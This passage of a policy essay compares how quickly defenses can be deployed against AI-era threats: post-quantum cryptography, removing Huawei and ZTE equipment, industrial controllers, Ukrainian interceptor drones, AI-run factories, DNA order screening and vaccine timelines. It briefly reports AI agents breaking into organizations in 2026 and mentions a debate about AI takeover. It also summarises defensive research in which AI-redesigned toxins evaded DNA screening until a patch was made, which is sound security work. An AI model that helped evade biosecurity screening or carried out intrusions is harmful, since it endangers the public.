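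The November papers on lattices make that exception harder to dismiss. Anthropic found no practical attack but became somewhat less confident that the mathematics behind the two standards will remain secure in the long run, Otto reports. Outside cryptographers also saw no threat to encryption in use, according to Soghoian. If the standards weaken, organizations will have to switch again, so they would be wise to make algorithms easy to replace during the current migration. NIST has already standardized one signature scheme that doesn't depend on lattices and chosen a backup for key exchange.

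American companies have stopped much of this testing for now. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November, according to sources in a Reuters report carried by Geo News. The NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do this work and a first look at their findings, but it is unclear whether the rules would be binding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to make these decisions. Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math", so foreign companies would do the research themselves.

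A pause can still gain time if other countries' models are far enough behind. One of the Reuters sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. That is slightly less than the notice Google gave for P-256, and less than half the time Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves to finish.

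## Telecom equipment, industrial controllers and interceptor drones

Software updates can't make a telephone network safe if the company that writes them is the threat. American officials came to see the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE as such a threat because they feared that China's government could use the companies' equipment to spy on calls or shut networks down. Many small rural carriers had bought the equipment because it was cheap. More than six years after Congress passed a law promising to pay for replacing it, they had finished fewer than half of the replacement projects. Ukraine's supply of interceptor drones reached 1,500 a day less than six months after its president asked for 1,000 a day. Manufacturers already knew how to make the electronics for both the replacement equipment and the drones, so most of the difference in speed came from purchasing, production and installation.

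### Removing Huawei and ZTE

The president signed the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 on March 12, 2020, according to a filing on omb.report. The law required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, to reimburse smaller carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of the equipment. Congress provided $1.9 billion at the end of 2020. That covered only 38% of the $4.98 billion in costs that the FCC approved, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026).

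The FCC could have helped fill the gap by auctioning unsold radio licenses, but its authority to hold auctions expired in March 2023, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. In December 2024 Congress ordered the FCC to auction the licenses and let it borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The FCC repaid the whole loan after the June 2026 auction, according to RBR's *FCC Repays Big Treasury Loan Following Auction Success*.

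| Date | Event | Months since the law |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | President signs the law | 0 |
| December 2020 | Congress provides $1.9 billion | 9 |
| December 2024 | Congress authorizes the $3.08 billion loan | 57 |
| May 2025 | Small carriers get full funding and a one-year deadline | 62 |
| May 2026 | Deadline passes | 74 |
| June 2026 | FCC reports 53 of 126 projects finished | 75 |

Carriers waited 62 of the 75 months for full funding. Once they had the money and a deadline, they worked much faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) lists 13 finished projects as of December 2025. If both reports counted the same thing, carriers completed three quarters of the finished projects in the six months before June 2026.

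A shortage of money explains only part of the delay. By the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved claims for $1.49 billion, less than Congress had provided in 2020. Carriers file claims only after spending the money, so the total lags behind the work. A small company also had good reason not to start tearing out its network when less than 40% of the cost was covered. But carriers evidently couldn't spend the new money as soon as it arrived.

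The FCC asks carriers every quarter what is delaying their work. In the latest 80 replies, 35% mentioned trouble getting equipment, up from 17% in the previous report. Equipment was hard to get partly because so many carriers were ordering at once, which lengthened waits and raised prices. Labor shortages were mentioned in 15% of replies and permits in 11%. Complaints about weather rose from 4% to 15%, probably in large part because of winter, since the replies were due at the end of March. Some carriers were waiting for permission to work on federal land, which delayed a security program that the federal government was itself funding. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) reports that the FCC gave 26 companies more time on May 1.

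AI could have done little about any of this. It can plan where new antennas should go and fill in permit applications, but a landowner or agency still has to give approval, and a crew has to climb the tower. AI could also check invoices, but the FCC, which had received 57,743 claims, already reviewed the average one in about 14 days, half the time it took a year earlier. Instant review would save a carrier about two weeks per claim in a program that has lasted more than six years.

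In the meantime, a group of Chinese spies known as Salt Typhoon broke into AT&T, Verizon and other large American carriers, as the public learned in autumn 2024. Removing every Huawei antenna in the country would not have stopped them, because they got in partly through known flaws in equipment from Western companies such as Cisco. The carriers could have patched those flaws.

### Controllers in power stations, waterworks and factories

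Industrial controllers are small, rugged computers that read sensors and operate pumps, valves and motors. Owners often keep them for 15 to 25 years, a period in which an office replaces its laptops several times. The controllers do the same job every day, and replacing one can mean rewiring a cabinet, rewriting the control program and testing the machinery again.

Installing a patch on an industrial controller may require stopping the machine it controls. Nuclear power stations stop to refuel every 18 to 24 months, and many refineries go several years between major shutdowns. If a plant stops every 18 months and a patch can come out at any time, the patch waits nine months on average to be installed. If AI then cuts the time needed to write the patch from two weeks to one day, the average time from discovery to installation falls from 288 days to 275.

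Under the security rules for North America's power grid, operators must check for new patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install a patch or write a plan for reducing the risk in some other way. A power company can therefore follow the rules and still run a controller with a known flaw until the next shutdown.

Some controllers will never get a patch because their makers have stopped supporting them or gone out of business. In February 2026, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, ordered civilian federal agencies to remove unsupported routers, firewalls and similar devices from the edges of their networks within 18 months. Those devices are much easier to replace than a controller in a working pump station.

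The SANS Institute, a security training company, surveys people who protect industrial systems. In its 2025 survey, 22% of organizations reported a security incident in the past year, and 40% of those incidents disrupted operations. Nearly a fifth of the incidents took more than a month to fix. Unauthorized access from outside accounted for half of the incidents, but only 13% of organizations had fully introduced advanced controls on remote access. Some organizations may have had incidents they didn't detect, so the 22% figure is probably too low.

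The figure for outside access is encouraging in one way, because owners can block outsiders without replacing a single controller. They have several methods:

- They can disconnect controllers from the internet and change the passwords that came with them.
- They can divide the network, so that someone who breaks into the office computers can't reach the machinery.
- They can put a filter in front of old controllers that passes only certain commands from certain computers.
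- They can use a one-way link, which sends readings out of the plant but physically can't carry anything back in.

In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water pressure station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller was reachable from the internet and probably still had its factory password, 1111. Workers switched to manual control, and the water kept flowing. Any of the four methods would have made the attack harder, and the first costs almost nothing.

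These protections are also much quicker to install than new controllers. Suppose a company has 1,000 controllers and replaces 5% of them a year. After three years, 850 old ones remain. If one filter can protect 50 controllers and the company installs two filters a month, all 1,000 are behind a filter in ten months. AI can speed this up by watching the network's traffic to learn which commands are normal, drafting the filter's rules and looking for forgotten connections. The filters can often also add encryption that the old controllers lack.

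Isolated systems can still be attacked. The Stuxnet program reached an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection, probably on a USB drive. Filters can't recognize every harmful command, because an order to open a valve looks the same whoever sends it. Manufacturers also want remote access to fix their machines, and each connection gives attackers another way in.

If isolation fails, the owner may have to send people out to repair hardware after all. In December 2025, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, they loaded damaged software onto some of the controllers, which then stopped working. The farms kept producing electricity, but grid operators lost contact with them. Although the hackers attacked over a network, technicians had to visit the sites to restore the equipment.

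### Ukraine's interceptor drones

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that carry explosives and crash into their targets. By mid-2025 so many were arriving that Ukraine couldn't get missiles fast enough to shoot them down. Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) reports that a Shahed can cost as little as $35,000, while a Patriot missile, the best-known American interceptor, costs over $3 million. According to Just Security, Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in a year, and Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months.

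An interceptor drone is a small, fast aircraft that rams a Shahed drone or explodes next to it. It costs $3,000 to $5,000. On July 25, 2025, President Zelensky asked manufacturers for 1,000 a day (President of Ukraine's *President Meets with Interceptor Drone Manufacturers* (2025)). United24 Media's *How Ukraine Started 2026 with Record Anti-Shahed Drone Production* (2026) reports that production had reached 1,500 a day by January 7, 166 days later.

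Official figures for deliveries broadly agree. The defense ministry's procurement agency was supplying nearly 950 a day in December, or about 29,000 a month, according to ArmyInform's *Almost 950 per day* (2025). Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Military units receive over 1,500 anti-Shahed drones daily* puts the average for December and January at over 1,500 a day, or about 46,000 a month. The smaller figure may leave out drones that units got in other ways. By late April, the military had received twice as many interceptors in 2026 as in all of 2025 (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine doubled all of 2025's interceptor drones in just four months* (2026)). If the 2025 total was close to the 100,000 that Ukraine produced that year, the 2026 rate was about 1,700 a day.

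Ukraine changed how it bought drones as well as how many it made. *Ukraine doubles supplies of interceptor drones for air defense* (2026) lists three channels: central contracts, a program that rewards units with equipment for successful strikes, and an online marketplace where units order directly from manufacturers. The marketplace lets soldiers choose the models that work and tell manufacturers about problems. But it had supplied only about 7,000 interceptors by early 2026, less than five days' worth at the winter rate. Most interceptors probably came through ordinary central contracts, which the government placed quickly because cities were under attack.

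Interceptors also suited rapid production because small workshops could assemble them from parts that the drone industry already made in large numbers. The world produced about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), so 100,000 interceptors were less than 1% of the total. An interceptor can also be useful with a success rate that would be unacceptable in a telephone exchange. The average in Air Force Times' account is just over 60%.

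Even that rate may be too high. In February 2026 interceptor drones flew about 6,300 missions and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, about one for every four missions. Presumably many flights never found a target, and some of those interceptors could land and fly again. If Ukraine had lost a $4,000 interceptor on every mission, each kill would have cost about $17,000, still half the price of a Shahed. Radar and crews would add to that cost, and some of the Russian drones were cheaper than Shaheds.

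The defense worked well until summer. In February, interceptor drones made more than 70% of the Shahed shootdowns over Kyiv. Ukraine's overall interception rate rose from 80.2% in December to 89.9% in March, even though Russia launched more, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's Air Defenses*. These numbers come from a government at war, and outsiders can't check most of them.

### Jet drones

Russia responded with jet-powered drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) counts about 350 launches in June and 1,500 in July. The new drones reach 650 kilometers an hour (NV, *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle*, 2026), while the fastest Ukrainian interceptors typically managed 300 to 400. Machine-gun crews used to have about a minute to react, but could now have as little as six seconds (Katola, *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward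 mass production after first kills*, 2026).

Ukraine had some warning, since an early jet model was in use by March and at least two Ukrainian companies were testing jet-powered interceptors by June (Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukrainian companies developing jet-powered interceptor UAVs*). But Harasym and his colleagues blame political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the change. On October 1, manufacturers estimated that building enough of the new interceptors and training pilots for them could take up to six months, according to ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026). The first generation took about as long to reach 1,500 a day.

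The interception rate recovered sooner than that. Ukraine stopped about 55% of jet drones in September, and on December 6 its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80% or more (Fenbert (2026), *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Ukraine shot down 2,688 jet drones in October by its defence ministry's count (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (2026), *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October*), nearly 80% more than in September.

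People in the cities may not have noticed much improvement, because Russia was launching more jet Shaheds. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 got past the defenses in one week in late November. The table gives the figures as daily averages.

| Drones | Launched per day | Share stopped | Not stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet drones, September | 91 | 55% | 41 |
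| Jet drones, one week in late November | 158 | 77% | 36 |
| Other drones, same week | 111 | 91% | 10 |

The share of drones that got through fell by half, but the number that got through fell by only about an eighth. One week may not be typical, but a rising interception rate doesn't guarantee that fewer drones get through.

It is also unclear how much of the recovery is due to the new interceptors. Drapatyi credited F-16 fighters, which were short of missiles, with 40% of the jet drones. Ukraine may have been using expensive weapons until cheap ones were ready.

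AI played a small part in the success of the first generation of interceptor drones. Pilots steered most of them by hand and either rammed the target or set off a charge beside it. A drone commander who goes by Phoenix told Military Times, in a report Air Force Times carried in March, that "AI features are nice, but sometimes they just aren't working". He wanted better radar more than AI features. A New York Times article that JL (2026) reposted in June reports dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November, while interceptors as a whole destroyed more than 1,500 drones in February alone.

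AI should matter more against jets, because a person has so little time to aim. *Next-generation interceptors*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes a system that automates 95% of the work, leaving the operator to choose the target. The developer has tested it in combat near Kharkiv. If such a system works reliably, it could also shorten deployment, since pilots would need less training and each could handle more drones. Once a factory has fitted an interceptor with a suitable camera and computer, software updates can improve its guidance. But the interceptor still needs an engine powerful enough to catch a jet, and the crew needs a radar that can detect one.

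Ukraine kept up as well as it did partly because Russia also had to build hardware. Russia spent the year putting up new assembly buildings at its drone plant in Alabuga and importing materials from China. It took Russia about three months to go from launching 350 jet drones a month to launching 2,730. Each drone can attack only once, whereas a hacker can use the same exploit against thousands of computers at almost no cost. Software attackers don't need to build factories, so a defender who has to wait for equipment falls behind them much sooner.

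Few countries at peace buy weapons this way. In February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland gave themselves a year to develop a cheap interceptor drone, drawing on Ukraine's experience, according to Defense News' *Infrastructure is the weapon* (2026). By that February, Ukraine had been receiving more than 1,000 interceptor drones a day for months.

### Would AI-run factories remove the limit?

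A sufficiently capable AI could in principle run the factories, build more of them and direct robots to install what they make. Tom Davidson, who argued with Kokotajlo about how much an AI takeover would need to build, has studied how quickly this might happen. *The industrial explosion*, which he wrote with Hadshar, describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. In the last stage, tiny machines build things at a very small scale. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, considers the case for an economy that doubles every week.

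Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure for robots by a different method in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder used American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today's economy consumes about four fifths of what it makes, because there would be nobody to work in extra factories. If factories could make their own workers, the economy could reinvest nearly everything. Binder calculates that, even without new technology, output would then double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction time is included.

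A tenfold rise within a few years has some historical support, but only for single products. According to Denain and Rivière, American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, a pace that raises output tenfold in a little over two years. The country did this by converting car factories and stopping civilian production. A whole economy can't expand that way, because it has no other economy to take factories and workers from. Synthetic rubber, which the United States had to start making almost from nothing, took four years even in wartime.

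Growth would also start slowly in Binder's model. There are few autonomous robots and few machines that make them, so total output would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. They deliberately leave out robots that build robots, which would speed up later rounds of construction much more than the first.

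Defenders might be worse off at first. Binder expects investors to bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, raising the price of physical goods in the short run. A water company that wants new controllers would compete with robot makers for parts and electricians. American carriers had a mild version of this problem when they all ordered telephone equipment in the same year.

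Binder answers several objections to the forecast itself. If people still have to do one task in twenty, output can grow twentyfold before it needs more people. Regulation may slow the expansion in one place, but factories will move to wherever the law allows them. This is plausible for factories but not for installation, because nobody can move a city's waterworks to a state with easier permits. Controllers have to go into existing plants, and Buterin's lamps and filters into existing buildings, so each owner has to agree.

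He also treats a few years of slow adoption as unimportant, because the date when AI will be able to do all human cognitive work is uncertain by decades. That makes sense for predicting the long-run size of the economy. But if factories delivered defensive equipment a few years after attackers gained new abilities, defenders would be exposed for all of those years.

Suppose today's factories can replace 5% of a country's controllers each year, so replacing them all takes 20 years. If output doubles every year, the job takes about 4.3 years. If output stays flat for three years while new factories are built, and then doubles every year, it takes about 6.2. Either would be much faster than 20 years, as long as crews could install the controllers at that pace and owners would shut down their plants for the work. But AI agents were already breaking into organizations across several sectors in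 autumn 2026, and the factory expansion hadn't started.

Defenders are therefore unlikely to get such factories in time for attacks that need little equipment, such as hacking or releasing a germ. They have a better chance against an attacker who also needs factories, for example to build an army of drones. In that case, it matters who starts first. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Either side could have the lead, and Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in such a race.

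Governments can shorten the slow first years without waiting for better AI. Denain and Rivière find that companies can refit an existing American car plant in 6 to 10 months, while a new plant takes two years or more. Governments would save even more time by choosing the plants, ordering the tools and approving a design in advance.

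## DNA order screening and vaccines: two defenses against biological attack

People can't wait for AI-run factories to protect them from a germ, but two defenses already exist. Companies that make DNA to order can use software to check each request and keep dangerous material from attackers, and vaccines protect people once a germ is spreading. In the best-documented cases, fixing the software was not much faster than getting a vaccine authorized. Researchers took ten months to correct a gap in the screening programs, and Moderna's Covid vaccine took a little over eleven months to go from a finished design to emergency authorization in the United States.

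### Checking orders for DNA

A biologist who needs a particular stretch of DNA usually orders it from a company, which makes it and ships it within days. Many companies first use software to compare the order with databases of sequences linked to toxins and germs, and flag any that look too similar, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. Careful companies also check who the customer is. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, assessed more than 200 other points at which someone might interrupt a biological attack and found none as promising as screening DNA orders (*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, 2026). Only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, mostly in a handful of countries.

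In fall 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that AI protein-design tools might rewrite a dangerous protein so that it still worked but no longer resembled anything in the screening databases. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann generated thousands of such designs on a computer and tested whether they would pass screening at two large DNA companies. Ticong (2025) reports in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds* that up to 100% of the designs got through.

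The researchers treated the gap like a software vulnerability, keeping it secret while they worked on a patch with the makers of the screening programs. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, the effort took ten months, and by the end DNA companies around the world had received the patch. The team waited until then to publish its findings in the journal Science, as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025).

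*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that after the patch, the programs caught an average of 97% of the designs that seemed more likely to work. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 100% that got through at first, which was the worst result in an early test at two companies. Before the patch, some programs already did reasonably well, while one missed more than 75% of the potential toxins. The 97% also leaves out designs that seemed less likely to work. The researchers judged this by computer simulation and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the designs would have been dangerous.

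*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) found that the patched programs work against today's common design tools, but that better tools could defeat them and no replacement is ready for use. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues for a replacement that would predict what a protein does instead of comparing it with known ones. AI would have to do much of that predicting, so the same progress in AI could help both attackers and defenders.

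Horvitz imagines screening programs that update themselves in the background, as Windows does. This is more realistic here than for PHP, because a few software makers and about 200 companies can coordinate in a way that millions of server owners can't. Distributing updates was the easy part of this defense, at least among companies that already screened orders.

### Companies that don't screen

NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, estimates that the companies in the industry's screening consortium hold about 80% of the world market, so about one order in five probably goes unscreened.

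Suppose a patch raises the detection rate at companies that screen from 25% to 97%. If dangerous orders were spread evenly over the market, companies would stop 78% of them instead of 20%. But if attackers can tell which companies don't screen, they can order from those, and the patch makes no difference to them.

IFP modeled how the risk falls as more companies screen orders. Going from 10% of companies to 20% barely reduces the risk, because a determined buyer who is turned away can try another company. Protection improves quickly above 50 to 60%, and IFP wants more than 80% of companies to screen by 2030. That target is harder to reach than NTI's 80% figure suggests, because NTI's figure is a share of the market rather than of companies. A few large companies can account for most orders while many small ones screen none.

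The model also assumes that attackers can't easily find out which companies screen orders. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that leads police to stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which. Uncertainty can therefore deter people, but the comparison fits poorly with IFP's own finding that 20% coverage is nearly worthless. One difference is that a thief who took a car with LoJack was likely to be arrested, while a customer whose order is refused may only lose some time. Screening would work more like LoJack if companies always reported suspicious orders to the police.

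AI has already made the checks cheaper. Free programs can compare sequences, so the main expense is finding out whether a customer is legitimate. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut that cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer, with at least the accuracy of a human reviewer. But a company still saves money by skipping the check, and it bears almost none of the cost of a pandemic. By IFP's count, fewer than 50 people in the world work full time on the problem. IFP argues that two decades of voluntary measures have failed to get enough companies to screen, and that governments will have to require it.

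### What the law requires

No general legal requirement to screen DNA orders was in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union in the second half of 2026.

| Place | Rule in the second half of 2026 | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, with full effect from October 2027 | Two bills in Congress to cover every supplier |
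| Britain | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Ministers considering legislation in August |
| European Union | None | Mandatory screening in the draft Biotech Act, still under discussion in July |

The American rule, which the White House issued on November 5, is the strictest of these. Suppliers have to screen orders with software verified by NIST, the standards agency, and report the ones that raise concern. Researchers who buy from suppliers that don't comply can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. But NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. A supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening.

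The rule also covers machines that make DNA in a laboratory, but not those already in use, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Science. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part on time.

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* asks suppliers to screen orders but can't compel them to. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports that by August 2026 ministers were considering making screening a legal requirement. The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025, and politicians and companies were still debating it seven months later, according to The Munich Eye's *EU Faces Scrutiny Over Biotech Competitiveness Measures*.

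RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) estimates that the yearly net benefit to Europe would be €193 million with voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion with a condition attached to research funding, and €4.6 billion with a requirement on everyone. The American rule resembles the second option, which in this model yields about a quarter of the third's net benefit. All three numbers depend on guesses about how likely a man-made epidemic is, so the ranking is more reliable than the amounts. Sentinel Bio, a donor that supports biosecurity work, helped pay for the analysis.

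Few companies seem to be fighting mandatory screening. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make DNA signed an open letter in June asking Congress to require it (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Companies that already screen would like their competitors to have the same costs.

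Even the partial American rule has been slow. President Trump ordered it in May 2025 and gave officials 90 days, but they took 18 months. The rule needs another 11 months to take full effect, for a total of 29 months, compared with ten for the patch. AI could help NIST draft standards and test screening programs, but Congress could have required screening without AI at any time in the past twenty years.

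Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against natural epidemics.

### Moderna's 340 days

Moderna's Covid vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for human cells to make one of the virus's proteins, so that the immune system learns to recognize it. Scientists in China released the virus's genetic sequence on January 11, 2020. Two days later, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the vaccine's sequence.

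They could design it that fast because much of the work was already done. A few years earlier, researchers studying MERS, a related disease, had discovered how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that produces the best immune response. Moderna had also spent a decade learning to make mRNA, and its process is nearly the same whatever protein the mRNA encodes.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of the total |
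|---|---|---|---|
| Making the first batch for trials | January 13 to February 7 | 25 | 7% |
| Testing and shipping that batch | February 7 to February 24 | 17 | 5% |
| Permission and preparation, up to the first volunteer | February 24 to March 16 | 21 | 6% |
| Early trials, up to the start of the main one | March 16 to July 27 | 133 | 39% |
| Main trial, up to the final result | July 27 to November 30 | 126 | 37% |
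| Review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | November 30 to December 18 | 18 | 5% |

If an AI had designed the vaccine instantly, Americans would have had it two days sooner, a saving of 0.6% of the 340 days the process took. The first volunteer got an injection 63 days after the design was finished. Most of the remaining time went into trials, which took 259 days, or 76% of the total. By Amdahl's law, making everything except the trials instantaneous would have sped up the process only 1.3-fold.

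These 340 days also leave out most of deployment. Moderna started making doses before it knew whether the vaccine worked, with the government carrying much of the financial risk. It still took until the end of March 2021 to deliver the first 100 million doses to the US government, enough for 15% of the population at two doses each. By late April, doses were no longer scarce, but the number of injections a day was falling because the most eager people had already had one. Half of all Americans had completed their first course of some Covid vaccine by August 6, 231 days after Moderna's authorization. About 30% still hadn't completed one when the government ended the health emergency in May 2023. Poor countries waited longer for supplies, and IFP notes that low-income countries needed more than two years to reach adequate coverage.

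### Why trials take months

In the main trial, about 15,000 people received the vaccine and about 15,000 a placebo. Moderna then waited for some of them to catch Covid in their daily lives. By the final analysis, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had fallen ill. Because the groups were almost the same size, the vaccine's efficacy was about 1 − 11/185, or 94%.

How long this takes depends on how common the disease is. If 0.5% of the placebo group fall ill each month, a trial of this size gets 75 cases a month from that group and needs two months to reach 150. If the disease is twice as common, one month is enough. Johnson & Johnson used forecasts from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to help place its Covid trial where the virus would be spreading. It later cut the trial from a planned 60,000 volunteers to roughly 40,000 because infections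 were so frequent.

Better forecasts would have helped Moderna less than these numbers suggest, because it also had to show that the vaccine was safe. The FDA wanted at least half of the volunteers to be two months past their last dose. Moderna reached that point in the second half of November, around the time it had enough cases. Finding places with more infections would therefore have saved little time unless the FDA had also accepted less safety data.

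Recruiting volunteers faster would have helped with both. Moderna took 87 days to enroll everyone, partly because it slowed down in September to include more Black and Hispanic volunteers. If it had enrolled people evenly over 30 days, the typical volunteer would have had a first dose on day 15 and a second on day 43, and would have finished two months of observation by day 103. The trial took 126 days, so this would have saved about three weeks. AI can search medical records for suitable people and answer their questions, but it can't shorten the two months of observation.

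AI also cannot make a trial reveal side effects that are too rare for its size. By the statistical "rule of three", if none of *n* people suffers a side effect, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. A trial with 15,000 vaccinated people can therefore rule out only side effects more common than about one in 5,000. In April 2021 American regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of a dangerous kind of blood clot among nearly seven million recipients. A trial of practical size would probably have missed a problem that rare. AI may do more good after authorization, by detecting such patterns early in health records.

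### Where AI could save time

AI has already shortened the wait between the last case a vaccine trial needs and the trial's result. Pfizer used software with machine learning to look for errors in its Covid trial data, and reported having the data ready for review 22 hours after reaching the required number of cases. The company said this saved a month. AI couldn't save as much time in the FDA's review, which took only 18 days for Moderna's vaccine. The agency gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in 2025. If a similar tool had halved Moderna's review, the vaccine would have arrived nine days earlier.

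Choosing the right dose could matter much more, because it affects how many doses a factory can make. Moderna sold its vaccine at 100 micrograms a dose. In one of its early trials, 50 micrograms had produced a similar level of antibodies, but the company took the larger dose into the main trial. If a model of the immune system had provided enough confidence in the smaller dose, each batch could have protected twice as many people. That would have meant relying on antibody levels, since no trial had shown that 50 micrograms prevented disease.

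In the factory, AI can adjust the process and predict when equipment will fail. It could also help replace slow quality tests. The usual test for contamination keeps samples warm for 14 days to see whether anything grows. Faster tests exist, but a manufacturer has to prove to regulators that a new test is as good as the old one, preferably before an emergency.

Designing and testing vaccines before an outbreak would save the most time. AI could be especially useful here, because nobody knows which germ will cause the next epidemic, and designing candidates for many families of virus would take a lot of work. In June 2022, South Korea approved a Covid vaccine based on a protein that researchers at the University of Washington had designed by computer. But it came too late to be of much use to most South Koreans, because more than 80% of them had already received two doses of other vaccines.

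### The 100 Days Mission

In June 2021 the British government and its advisers proposed to the G7 that the world should be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, worked out what this 100 Days Mission would require. The 100 days end when a vaccine is ready for its first authorization and for large-scale production, so the goal doesn't include getting it to everyone.

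CEPI started from the 326 days between the release of the Covid sequence and the first authorization of Pfizer's vaccine, in Britain. It estimated that combining the best practices of all the Covid vaccine makers would bring this down to about 250 days. Getting from 250 to 100 would take much more preparation before an outbreak and a different view of how much evidence a vaccine needs before its first use. So about two thirds of the saving depends on things that people have to do or decide in advance. CEPI lists five areas to work on:

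- a library of prototype vaccines for different virus families
- networks of hospitals ready to start trials
- faster ways to find the immune responses that predict protection
- factories that can quickly produce the first experimental batches
- better surveillance, to recognize an outbreak earlier

If scientists know what antibody level protects people, they can measure antibodies instead of waiting to count infections. Moderna needed 42 days to make and test its first batch. Giving two doses four weeks apart and allowing two weeks for the immune system to respond takes another 42. That leaves 16 of 100 days for getting permission, recruiting volunteers and reviewing the results. AI could shorten the manufacturing and testing and make the 16 days more realistic, but it could not shorten the 42 days needed for the doses and immune response.

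A similar shortcut has worked for a vaccine that regulators already knew well. On June 30, 2022, the FDA asked manufacturers to update their Covid boosters for the latest variants, and it authorized the new versions 62 days later. It relied on human data from a closely related booster and on animal tests of the new one. Low uptake then limited the benefit, because only about 17% of Americans ever got that booster.

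On January 30, 2025, Uganda's government announced an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola with no approved vaccine. Four days later, researchers began vaccinating patients' contacts in a trial. They already had doses of an experimental vaccine in the country and a trial plan that officials had seen before. Such preparation can bring the start of a trial forward by months. But the outbreak ended with only 14 confirmed and probable cases, far too few to measure how well the vaccine worked.

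A 2024 study in *The Lancet Global Health* estimated that meeting the goal of a vaccine within 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million Covid deaths by the end of 2021. More investment in production and health systems would have raised that by about a third, to about 11 million, so most of the estimated benefit came from speed.

### Money for preparation

The United States has meanwhile cut funding for mRNA vaccine development. In May 2025 the health department canceled an award of about $766 million to Moderna for mRNA vaccines against bird flu and other flu strains that might cause a pandemic. In August it said it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that these vaccines failed to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections such as Covid and flu, and that the money would go to safer, broader methods.

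Vaccine protection against catching Covid did fade within months and weaken as the virus changed, but protection against dying, which matters most in a deadly epidemic, lasted much better. The older methods Kennedy prefers also lack mRNA's main advantage in an emergency, which is that a factory can switch to a new design within weeks. Growing influenza vaccine in chicken eggs, still the most common method, takes around six months from choosing a strain to having large quantities.

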